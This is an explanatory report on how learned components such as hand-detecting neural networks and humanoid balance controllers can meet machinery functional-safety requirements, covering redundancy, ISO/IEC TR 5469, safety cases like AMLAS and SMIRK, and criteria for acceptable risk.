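The robot arm becomes harmless when it stops, but a walking robot that loses power falls over. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, studied this problem with a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot. The robot carries a small cube between two stations along a conveyor, in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. If someone interrupts the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sends a stop signal by radio. A program on the robot's onboard computer receives the signal and instructs the balance controller to make the robot stand still.

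In the Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the chain ends in two contactors that cut the power. They contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour to a total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ for the whole chain, far below the limit for PL e. The humanoid has no such contactors because it needs power to keep its balance and remain safe. Nobody has established a failure rate for its balance controller, a proprietary program on a computer without a safety rating. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap", because existing standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. They do not claim a performance level for the complete system. A balance controller written by hand would have the same problem, so the gap does not come from learning alone.

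Stopping also takes a long time. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the electronics and the radio link together normally take 109, and the robot then needs between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. That total includes a radio delay of 39 milliseconds, but the timer that detects a lost signal allows up to 192, which brings the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2 metres in 1.3. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

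The designer also cannot simply demand a harder stop, because braking too abruptly may topple the robot. A robot with both feet on the ground can brake quickly, but one in mid-step usually has to put its foot down first.

Ding and colleagues have so far reported stopping trials only for a lost connection. They interrupted the connection in four ways, for example by switching off the radio access point, and ran three trials of each. The robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that falls in one stop out of five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of passing all twelve. Trials in which a person enters the cell while the robot is walking or handling the cube are still to come. For now, the researchers recommend limiting the walking speed and the number of stops, and physically protecting people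 from a falling robot.

### Two networks instead of one

If no conventional checker can recognise a hand, a designer might add a second network to check the first and stop the saw whenever either detects a hand. If each network misses one hand in 10,000 (p = 10⁻⁴) and their errors are independent, both miss the same hand with probability p², or once in 100 million approaches.

Networks trained on similar images are likely to share some of their errors. Let β be the share of each network's misses that always affect both, and let the remaining misses be independent. The probability that both miss a hand is then:

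q = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Ding and colleagues use a β of 0.1 as a conservative value for redundant hardware. This makes q about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher than with independent errors. The table shows how many hands none of the networks would detect in 100 million approaches. With three networks, a shared error is assumed to affect all three.

| Share of misses in common | Two networks | Three networks |
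|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 per cent | 101 | 100 |
| 10 per cent | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With ten approaches an hour, PL d allows ten misses in 100 million approaches. Two independent networks would meet this limit easily, but a pair that shares only 1 per cent of its misses would exceed it tenfold. A third network barely helps if the networks share errors. The value of 10 per cent may be far too low for networks, because it comes from hardware. Two networks whose training images lacked padded gloves could share most of their misses.

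To meet the limit, the second network may miss only about one in 1,100 of the approaches that the first misses. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the developers would need, by the rule of three, about 3,300 misses by the first network, none of them shared by the second. If the first network misses one approach in 10,000, collecting that many misses takes about 33 million approaches. Testing the pair directly would take 30 million. A second network therefore does not remove the need for a test of tens of millions of approaches unless the developers have other strong evidence that the two networks fail independently.

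Diversity can provide some of that evidence. Morikawa and Matsubara propose three or more components that either use different kinds of input or have different models, training data and development teams. Different inputs seem more promising for the saw. A thermal camera does not depend on the colour of a glove, but thick padding also hides the warmth of the hand. Morikawa and Matsubara know of no general method for using this diversity to lower the SIL required of each component, so each may still need the full set of development measures. The second network also adds its own false alarms, and the saw stops when either network raises one.

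### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

Designers had no common vocabulary for these arrangements before ISO/IEC TR 5469 appeared in January 2024. The report distinguishes three uses of artificial intelligence: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. A more detailed scale has six usage levels. The joinery examples are illustrative.

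| Level | Role of the artificial intelligence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | Network that stops the saw for a hand |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system without making such decisions | Network that diagnoses brake wear |
| B1 | Serves only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | Tool that generates the stopping program |
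| B2 | Serves only in development, and no automated decision by the function is possible | Tool that helps to develop a brake-wear display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Planner that changes how often the robot's controller must act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of sufficient separation | Network that counts finished boards |

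The other scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not sufficient, but additional requirements and methods can make up for what they lack. For class III, no known methods can do so. One network can contain elements of different classes. The program library that performs its multiplications may belong to class I, while ISO/IEC considers the deep learning model itself more likely to belong to class II or III.

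The existing methods of risk reduction apply to class I and to everything at level D. Class II at the other levels needs appropriate additional requirements. The report offers no solution for class III at levels A1 to C. Continuing learning is possible only at level D.

The border between levels C and D therefore matters, but it is not always clear. Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen forecasts at level D because the shutdown works independently. But ISO/IEC's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the forecasts are likewise meant to help operators avoid a shutdown. Level C seems the safer classification unless the designer can show that the shutdown would be adequate however often it has to act.

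André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised both scales while TR 5469 was still a draft. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, they object that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system. A network that stops a saw and one that stops a machine for cutting foam would both be at A1, although the first protects against losing a finger and the second perhaps against a bruise. The required SIL or PL arguably already reflects this difference, but that answers the objection only if the additional requirements for class II also become stricter with the SIL. TR 5469's classification contains no such graded list.

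Steimers and Bömer's objection to the technology classes is harder to answer. The classes depend on whether a technology complies with existing or future functional safety standards, but TR 5469 was written because the existing ones did not deal with artificial intelligence. The draft classified technologies without considering their particular features, and Steimers and Bömer thought that the chapter on properties such as complexity would have been a better basis. The published version links the classes to a set of desired properties and calls the factors in that chapter highly relevant. However, it still defines class I by the existing standards, so engineers who agree on every feature of a network can still disagree about its class.

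### From a technical report to requirements

TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC is developing its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, in a joint working group of experts on artificial intelligence and on functional safety. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry for the German edition, the first part will contain requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use with existing functional safety standards. The second part provides guidance on the same subjects. The proposal for the second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, retains the three uses from TR 5469, including conventional safety functions that protect a system that uses artificial intelligence.

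The comment period for the third part, the examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development in October 2026. The robot arm's manufacturer can build its safety controller without waiting for TS 22440, because existing standards cover the controller. The saw's manufacturer has more to gain from the specification, because the saw has no conventional controller to override its network when the network misses a hand.

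## Can a structured safety argument close the gap left by testing?

The saw's manufacturer cannot run enough tests to show that the network meets PL d, and no conventional controller can take over its task. But the manufacturer also knows how the engineers collected the training images, how the saw reacts to a dirty lens and how joiners work. A safety case combines such knowledge with the test results. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular surroundings. Many engineers use the broader term "assurance case", which also covers arguments about other properties, such as security.

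### A small safety case for the saw

*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a tree. The top claim is that the system is safe. The claims below support it only if certain assumptions hold. Evidence, such as test records, is at the bottom.

For the saw, the top claim might be that the hand detection misses at most one approach in ten million, which is the PL d limit at ten approaches an hour. In the following illustrative case, five claims support it. One concerns a separate supervision program that compares each image with the training images and stops the blade if the difference is too large.

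| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the training images cover the hands, gloves, light and dust found in joineries | Survey of 50 joineries, second check of all labels | Other customers' joineries are similar |
| Model: every saw runs the version that the engineers examined | Training log, comparison of installed files | The saw's computer produces the same scores as the laboratory's |
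| Tests: the network misses at most one approach in a million | 3 million approaches without a miss | **Test approaches resemble those in joineries (greatest doubt)** |
| Supervision: the program stops the blade for at least nine in ten of the hands that the network misses | 30 misses provoked with odd gloves and dirty lenses, all caught | Provoked misses resemble those in joineries |
| Use: joiners wear only permitted gloves and clean the lens | Training records, visits to 20 joineries | Joiners behave the same way without visitors |

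By the rule of three, the tests alone support an upper limit of one miss in a million, which is ten times too high. The supervision program has to supply the missing factor of ten. Catching all of 30 misses is enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in at most one case in ten. This reduces the number of test approaches the manufacturer needs from 30 million to 3 million. But the network missed nothing in the ordinary tests, so the engineers had to provoke the 30 misses. The argument therefore assumes that the program would catch misses in a real joinery just as reliably, though these may be of another kind.

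The step from the test rig to the joinery is the most doubtful. If the survey missed padded gloves, the training images and the tests lack them too, and the supervision program may never have been tried with them. One omission can therefore undermine three claims that look independent in the table.

A safety case at least shows an assessor where to look. Adler and Klaes point out that an auditor can check every document that a safety standard demands, but the standard doesn't explain why those documents show that the system is safe. Their example is an infrared camera that detects workers only if their clothes let enough heat through. Someone who writes this assumption down may decide to restrict what people wear. A supplier can also write a separate case for the camera, and the machine's manufacturer then has to show that the machine satisfies the supplier's assumptions.

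### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a process for developing a learned component and a template for the argument at each stage:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the machine's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. If another device also protects the operator, they can ask less of the component.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. For the saw, these could be a maximum miss rate and a condition that it holds for every position of the hand.
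3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and collect separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train several candidate networks, record their decisions and choose the network that best meets the requirements.
5. **Verification.** They test the chosen network on data that its developers have never seen. The people who collect these data look for realistic ways to make the network fail.
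6. **Deployment.** They install the network in the machine, test the whole system and plan how it should respond to wrong inputs and outputs.

The guidance is most specific about data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In its example of a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign, engineers distinguish seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of concealment, which makes 16,856 combinations. They are unlikely to find images for all of them, but they can list the gaps and explain why each is harmless. Accuracy depends on labels, and Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a network made 30 per cent fewer errors with better labels, produced by having three specialists resolve disagreements through a joint judgement instead of a majority vote.

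AMLAS is designed mainly for components that learn before use, like the saw's frozen network. It assumes that engineers have already correctly defined the acceptable level of risk and the machine's safety requirements. A flawless AMLAS case could therefore still support a limit that is too lax.

### When is the data sufficient?

Kläs, Adler and colleagues propose a different structure in *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases for Safety-Critical AI* because of problems with AMLAS. One problem, summarised by Wolny and colleagues, is that AMLAS breaks the claim that a system is sufficiently safe into two claims that depend on each other: that the training data is sufficiently good and that the network is sufficiently correct. This dependence undermines the benefit of breaking a claim down, which is that an assessor can examine each part separately.

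Suppose the saw's developers have 2,000 images of gloved hands. That may be enough for one network to learn to recognise gloved hands, while another needs 20,000. To judge whether 2,000 images are sufficient, an assessor has to look at the network's performance. But the measured performance means little unless the test data are sufficient too.

Hawkins and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this. They say in their guidance that data alone cannot guarantee that a network meets its requirements, and need only be good enough to make such a network possible. They also describe the stages as interdependent and expect engineers to repeat them. This advice is sensible, but an assessor cannot use it to determine when the data are sufficient.

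Treating training data and test data differently makes the argument less circular. If the finished network meets a numerical limit in a good test, its training data were good enough, however few images they contained. Whether the test is good depends on how closely its data match conditions in the joineries, and an assessor can examine that without knowing anything about the network. But this does not change the most doubtful step in the saw's safety case. Kläs and colleagues instead split the safety case near the top into two main claims, based on two complementary criteria for acceptable risk, and illustrate this with part of a case for an automated guided vehicle.

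### A published case: braking for pedestrians

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians, and published the resulting safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compares that part of the image with the training data and can block the braking if it differs too much from that data.

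The veto exists because needless braking at speed can kill, and the driver can do nothing about it. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake. The priorities are reversed on the saw, where a needless stop does little harm, so an unfamiliar image should stop the blade.

Borg and colleagues limited the operating conditions to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the car travelling at no more than 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for these simple conditions, AMLAS required 34 documents and other items of evidence. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images, with the following results.

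| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The veto solved this but made misses within 50 metres about 18 times as frequent. Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met every requirement.

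The published figures also support a less favourable conclusion. The training images showed three adults in casual or business clothes, while the final test used a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The veto added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. If each person appears in about a third of the images at that distance, SMIRK missed roughly 8 per cent of those showing the construction worker. This is above the 7 per cent limit, although the average of 3.2 per cent is well below it. The veto probably rejected the construction worker as a non-pedestrian because the training images contained no similar clothes.

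In the last row of the table, the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1 per cent of runs, but the test report uses a limit of 3 per cent. The result was 2.3 per cent, which passes only under the looser limit.

The 93 per cent limit came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked in simulation that it suited SMIRK, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents. Their limits also apply to single images, and a car takes many images of the same pedestrian, so the limits are not directly comparable with the saw's one miss in ten million approaches.

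In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. The car still hit two pedestrians because they were too close when the radar detected them. One was running towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and similar objects, SMIRK never braked. It also passed all 38 scenarios when they were repeated with slightly different distances and speeds.

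These results hold only for the simulator. Its roads contained only what the researchers had put there, so the network encountered few objects that it could confuse with a person. All pedestrians reflected radar in the same way. The veto was unreliable at close range, so the researchers switched it off below 10 metres. They state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and report that their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability.

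Still, publication is a strength of this safety case, because outsiders can find the construction worker in the tables. As of 2025, Wolny and colleagues had found no detailed safety case for artificial intelligence in machinery, although the German research project ExamAI had recommended writing them. They also note that ISO 13849, IEC 61508 and TR 5469 do not cover safety cases, whereas they are a core concept in ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to road vehicles. They propose developing a public example for a machine, so that anyone can challenge its arguments.

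### Is a good process enough?

Corrado Mattiuzzo of KAN raised a more basic objection in 2021. He accepts that the nuclear and aviation industries have long relied on arguments that offer strong circumstantial evidence instead of proof. But he says this approach defines safety mainly by how people develop and check a product, and no longer by properties that anyone can verify on the product itself. For example, an inspector can measure how quickly a light curtain reacts but not how well data was managed. Someone would have to show that such criteria are complete and reliable before they could offer protection comparable to that of European product safety law.

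The objection applies to conventional software too, since a SIL claim for software also rests on a record of development work. A safety case can also include properties of the product. Dong and colleagues start with a tolerable accident rate for the whole system, search systematically for deviations that could cause an accident, and trace each one to its possible causes. This gives a maximum error probability for the network, and the rest of the argument has to show that the network stays within it. An inspector can check the network against this figure, as far as testing allows.

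Completeness is harder to defend. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) proposes building a safety case by systematically showing that a system is free of known AI-specific problems. This gives assessors a list to work through, but it may omit the problem that causes the accident. Mattiuzzo's condition is more convincing as a demand for evidence that safety cases work than as a literal requirement. Taken literally, it would also rule out conventional machines, because nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

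Wolny and colleagues concede that the empirical support for safety cases is weak, citing a paper whose authors include Ibrahim Habli and Richard Hawkins, two of the developers of AMLAS. They reply that the same is true of many methods in software engineering because convincing experiments are laborious and expensive. Without stronger evidence, a manufacturer can't say how much a safety case reduces the risk.

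A safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that its writers had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The saw's manufacturer could reduce the risk of false reassurance by paying someone to look for flaws in the case, for example by visiting joineries to find gloves that the tests left out.

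KAN's later article *Safety in AI systems* is more favourable to assurance cases than Mattiuzzo is. It says they appear suitable for technologies that people have too little experience of using in safety-critical applications. But that lack of experience also makes the arguments harder to judge, so an assessor should be more suspicious of a case for a new kind of network than of one for a familiar kind.

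### Expressing doubt in numbers

Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd examine how uncertainty weakens such arguments in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). In later work with a colleague, they use subjective logic, a form of probability that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. The overall probability is

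P = b + a·u

where a is the probability that one would assume without any evidence, here ½. If r observations support the claim and s contradict it, a common rule sets b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2) and u = 2/(r + s + 2).

A saw manufacturer claims that a customer's joinery resembles the test conditions. It visits two joineries, and both do. This gives b = 0.5, d = 0 and u = 0.5, so P is 0.75. Another manufacturer visits 400 joineries, of which 300 resemble the test conditions. P is again 0.75, but u is only 0.005. The first manufacturer should visit more joineries, while the second already knows that a quarter of them differ and has to improve the saw or restrict its sale.

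Doubts also accumulate across a case. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each of the saw's five claims can be 77 per cent confident that all five hold, if the claims are independent. Depending on how the claims are related, that figure could be between 75 and 95 per cent. If confidence in the test claim is only 70 per cent, confidence in the whole case cannot exceed 70 per cent, even if the other four claims are certain. The manufacturer would then gain little from a better training log and should spend the money on more realistic tests.

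Such figures are useful for finding the weakest claim, but their absolute values are less trustworthy because nobody has recorded how often claims that assessors rated at 95 per cent turned out to be true.

### Release in stages

Experience with the first machines can strengthen the doubtful steps in the safety argument. Wolny and colleagues describe a gradual introduction that starts with a few demonstrators under human supervision, as with driverless taxis. The manufacturer collects data on the assumptions in the safety case and, if the data support them, sells more machines that need less supervision. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the gaps* also proposes criteria for deciding when to deploy a system and for checking its safety after deployment.

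Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini analysed this mathematically for driverless cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). A simplified calculation with illustrative figures conveys the idea. Suppose the safety case leaves an assessor 90 per cent confident that the saw's hand detection has no serious weakness. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, a weakness causes injuries at an unknown constant rate λ. After t hours of use without an injury, the probability of at least one injury in the next s hours is

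P = 0.1·e^(−λt)·(1 − e^(−λs)) / (0.9 + 0.1·e^(−λt))

The assessor doesn't know λ and therefore uses the value that makes P largest. Hours count across all saws.

| Length of the next stage compared with all use so far | Highest probability of an injury |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4% |
| Equal | 2.6% |
| Ten times | 7.3% |

Small steps therefore keep the risk of each new stage low. But the first stage has no earlier record to rely on, and if it is long enough, its risk can approach the full 10 per cent. The main benefit of starting small is that a hidden weakness can appear on ten saws instead of 5,000. As with any operating record, the earlier hours provide little evidence if the network or its use changes.

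Somebody has to bear the risk of the early stages. In a driverless taxi, a safety driver can often intervene in time, but nobody watching a saw could stop its blade within a tenth of a second. The first operators would therefore also need a conventional device, such as the circuit that detects a finger on the blade. If the AI missed a finger, the circuit would limit the injury to a small cut, and the manufacturer would learn of the miss.

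The difficult decision comes when the manufacturer wants to sell saws without the circuit. Without it, operators depend on the network, and the operators in the first joineries bear a risk that makes the saw safer for later customers. Those first operators should at least know this and be free to refuse. If the circuit stays and achieves the required risk reduction alone, the network is only an assistance system, and its safety case no longer has to support a claim of one miss in ten million.

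## How is the acceptable level of risk set, and should it be the same for a learned component?

The saw's target of one miss in ten million approaches follows from PL d, which comes from the risk graph. The experts who designed the graph had to decide how much risk an operator should bear, but the graph doesn't include a figure for it. European law doesn't set one either. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, but doesn't specify how low it must be. Engineers use four main criteria to set a figure, and these can lead to different decisions about the same saw.

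Suppose a joiner using an ordinary table saw has a 1 in 500 chance of losing a finger each year. The camera stops the blade in nine out of ten cases where the joiner would otherwise lose a finger, which lowers the chance to 1 in 5,000. These figures, like the later ones for saws, are illustrative.

The risk of injury cannot be determined from the network's miss rate alone. At ten approaches an hour and 2,000 hours a year, a hand comes too close 20,000 times a year. On the ordinary saw, only one approach in ten million results in a lost finger, because joiners nearly always pull back in time. A network could meet the PL d limit and still miss exactly the hands that are not pulled back in time. The criteria below therefore apply to injuries rather than misses.

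### As low as reasonably practicable

The usual British criterion is that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Whoever creates the risk has to keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, treats an annual risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for nearly all workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk in return for a benefit, provided it is ALARP.

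The upper limits rarely decide whether a risk is acceptable, because workers' actual risks are usually well below them. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 British farm, forestry and fishery workers died in accidents at work, as did 1 in 21,000 construction workers. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts the annual risk for British workers at less than 1 in 100,000. The limits also apply only to deaths. The camera saw cuts off a finger of one joiner in 5,000 each year. If one severe saw injury in 1,000 is fatal, it kills one joiner in five million each year, and that risk of death counts as broadly acceptable.

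Comparing costs and benefits therefore matters more for the saw. Suppose the circuit that detects a finger on the blade would lower the risk further, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000 a year, and add £300 to the price. Fitting it to 1,000 saws, each used by one joiner, would cost £300,000 and prevent 1.5 injuries over ten years, or £200,000 per injury prevented. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million. If preventing the loss of a finger is worth a tenth of that, the circuit costs twice its benefit. That is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the manufacturer has to fit it. At £3,000 per saw, the circuit would cost twenty times its benefit, and the manufacturer could leave it out.

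HSE does not let such calculations replace good practice. If good practice requires a guard over moving parts, the guard must be fitted even if someone uses the machine only briefly.

### At least as safe as the existing system

French railway engineers require a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. "Overall" means that it may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another. The camera saw easily passes when compared with the ordinary saw, because its risk is ten times lower. But suppose a competitor already sells a saw that has the finger-detecting circuit and no camera, with a risk of 1 in 10,000. The camera saw is twice as dangerous as that saw, so it fails.

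The criterion has the advantage of not requiring anyone to assign a monetary value to an injury. But it depends on which machine counts as comparable, and there may be none if the learned component does something no earlier technology could do.

### Minimum endogenous mortality

The next criterion compares the risk from a machine with the risk of dying from any cause at the safest age. Global Railway Review describes this minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) approach as a limit on the risk to an individual. The 1999 edition of the railway standard EN 50126 shows how to calculate it. In developed countries, children between 5 and 15 have the lowest death rate, which the standard puts at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A single technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, since people use many such systems:

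2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

The standard allows ten times as many serious injuries, or 1 in 10,000 people a year. The rate for the camera saw is 1 in 5,000, twice this limit.

MEM sets a fixed limit that manufacturers cannot relax by citing costs. However, the limit rests on a conventional choice of one twentieth, and children's death rates in rich countries have since fallen, so the same reasoning would now produce a stricter limit. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel et al., 2022) traces the target values in existing safety standards back to MEM.

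### A positive balance against human performance

A machine has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm than people doing the same task. The idea is common in automated driving. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made a positive risk balance a condition for licensing automated cars.

Suppose forklift drivers in a warehouse severely injure someone once every 200,000 hours, and a driverless truck does so once every 300,000. The truck has a positive balance because it causes fewer severe injuries than the drivers. But if all its accidents result from dangerous failures of its safety function, its rate of such failures is more than three times the PL d limit of one per million hours. A buyer who insists on PL d would therefore keep the human drivers and their higher injury rate.

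During many cuts on an ordinary table saw, only the joiner's attention keeps their hand away from the blade. The camera saw has a clearly positive balance by comparison, but the average hides differences between joiners. Suppose half of all joiners are careful and have a risk of 1 in 10,000 on the ordinary saw. The other half must then average about 1 in 260 to give the overall average of 1 in 500. If everyone comes to rely on the camera and their risk becomes 1 in 5,000, the average falls tenfold but the careful joiners' risk doubles.

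The camera saw therefore passes or fails depending on the criterion:

| Criterion | Yardstick | Camera saw at 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's guideline for deaths | 1 death in a million a year | Broadly acceptable |
| ALARP | Circuit for £300 | Fails until it has the circuit |
| GAMAB, ordinary saw | 1 injury in 500 | Passes |
| GAMAB, competitor's saw | 1 injury in 10,000 | Fails |
| MEM | 1 injury in 10,000 | Fails |
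| Positive risk balance | Average joiner, 1 injury in 500 | Passes |

### Why the choice is a value judgement

Measurement cannot settle which row of the table should count. In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues argue that people accept options, each with its own risk, costs and benefits, rather than risks in isolation. A joiner may reasonably accept a saw with a risk of 1 in 5,000 if the only alternative has a risk of 1 in 500, but reject it once a saw with a risk of 1 in 10,000 is available at the same price. On this view, no level of risk is acceptable for every purpose.

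Fischhoff and colleagues examine three ways to decide what risk is acceptable. Experts can use their professional judgement, analysts can weigh costs against benefits, or people can infer an acceptable level from what society has tolerated before. All three involve value judgements. Cost-benefit analysis has to put a monetary value on a lost finger, for example, and a comparison with the past assumes that the past level was right. GAMAB and MEM both make this assumption. But joiners may have put up with a risk of 1 in 500 only because nobody offered them anything better.

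Published limits vary accordingly. A list in Water Power Magazine gives tolerable annual risks of death from 1 in 1,000 for dams in Canada to 1 in a million for American nuclear facilities. In *Is it safe enough*, van Veen (2014) points out that the risk matrix, a coloured chart of probability against severity used by railway companies, has a similar weakness because its users choose the values along the axes themselves.

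Sometimes the public wants stricter control than these numbers suggest. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for providers of adventure activities, although HSE's figures showed a low historical risk. People expected a very high standard of care from organisations that look after the young.

Some choices are still better than others. A manufacturer who compares the camera saw with an ordinary saw in one brochure and with a competitor's saw in another is being inconsistent, regardless of how bad anyone thinks it is to lose a finger. People can also give reasons for a criterion, and the most important ones concern who has to live with the risk.

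### Who bears the risk and who decides

Hansson objects to judging a risk by its size alone. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from the principle that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Modern life would be impossible if this right had no exceptions, so he allows people to impose a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but most of them also benefit from being able to drive. Adding up one person's injuries and another person's profits doesn't meet this condition.

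The joiner who uses the saw bears nearly all the risk of injury. The owner of the joinery gains from faster work, and the manufacturer gains from the sale. If the camera only makes the saw safer, the joiner gains too. This changes if the owner uses the camera to justify higher cutting rates or to hire less experienced people. The risk can therefore be fair in one joinery and unfair in another with the same injury rate.

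HSE's limits reflect part of this concern. The limit for members of the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because the risk is imposed on them, whereas workers are paid and can in principle leave. But an apprentice who needs the job has little choice about using the saw, so accepting a wage is weak evidence of consent to the risk.

British law requires employers to involve workers and their safety representatives. But by the time a joinery buys a saw, the manufacturer has chosen the threshold at which the blade stops. Workers would have to influence that decision earlier, through standards committees or trials. One route in Germany is KAN, where trade unions and employers both have seats. The method HSE described in 2001 for setting limits on hazardous substances could be a model. One group assessed the scientific evidence, another weighed it against cost and practicability,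 and both included representatives of employers and employees. For the saw, engineers could estimate the injury rate, and a second group that includes joiners could decide whether it is low enough.

In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to HSE, he believed that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. This principle is hard to apply to a neural network because few people can judge a miss rate. That is a good reason for manufacturers to publish their estimates as an expected number of lost fingers, which people can judge.

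### The same level for every technology

Two cases help to decide whether a learned component needs its own acceptable level of risk. In the first, a network replaces a proven guard. An automatic saw has a hood with an interlock that lets the blade turn only while the hood is closed. With this guard, one operator in 100,000 suffers a severe injury each year. Opening and closing the hood takes ten seconds per board, so the manufacturer wants to replace the hood with a camera and a network. This would raise the annual risk of severe injury to 1 in 20,000.

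The other case is a table saw for curved and odd-shaped pieces, where neither a hood nor a powered feeder will work. A camera reduces the risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000.

Braband and Schäbe give the clearest argument for treating all technologies alike. They explain that engineers determine the SIL by treating the control system as a black box and looking only at the consequences of a failure and at other ways to reduce the risk. It makes no difference whether the box contains relays, a conventional program or a neural network. Only the rules for checking whether the system achieves the SIL may differ.

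This is convincing from the joiner's point of view, because a lost finger is the same injury whichever technology failed. It also stops manufacturers from avoiding a strict limit by calling a component intelligent. Railways already apply their general rules to learned systems. According to Europe's Rail (2025), the German operator DB Fernverkehr bases its safety argument for automated train inspection on an existing maintenance standard and the European regulation for assessing railway risks.

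Setting the same acceptable level of risk for a learned component gives the right answer for the automatic saw. Among 5,000 operators, the hood allows one severe injury every 20 years, and the camera would allow one every four years. The operators would bear the extra risk, while the owner would benefit from the ten seconds saved.

On the table saw, the result is worse. A limit of 1 in 100,000 rules out the camera and, if joineries keep their old saws, leaves joiners with a risk of 1 in 500. Among 5,000 joiners, that means ten lost fingers a year instead of one with the camera. Adler and Klaes warn that rules which make no provision for AI may keep machines that would increase safety off the European market. They also doubt that learned components can meet the stricter SILs, because networks for common classification tasks usually err in one case in ten to one in 1,000, far more often than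 SIL 4 permits.

### A stricter level

Advocates of a stricter level can argue that people know less about how a network fails, and that manufacturers copy any error into every machine they sell. HSE's general approach offers some support, because it shifts towards more stringent measures as uncertainty grows, especially where the harm would be irreversible, as the loss of a finger usually is.

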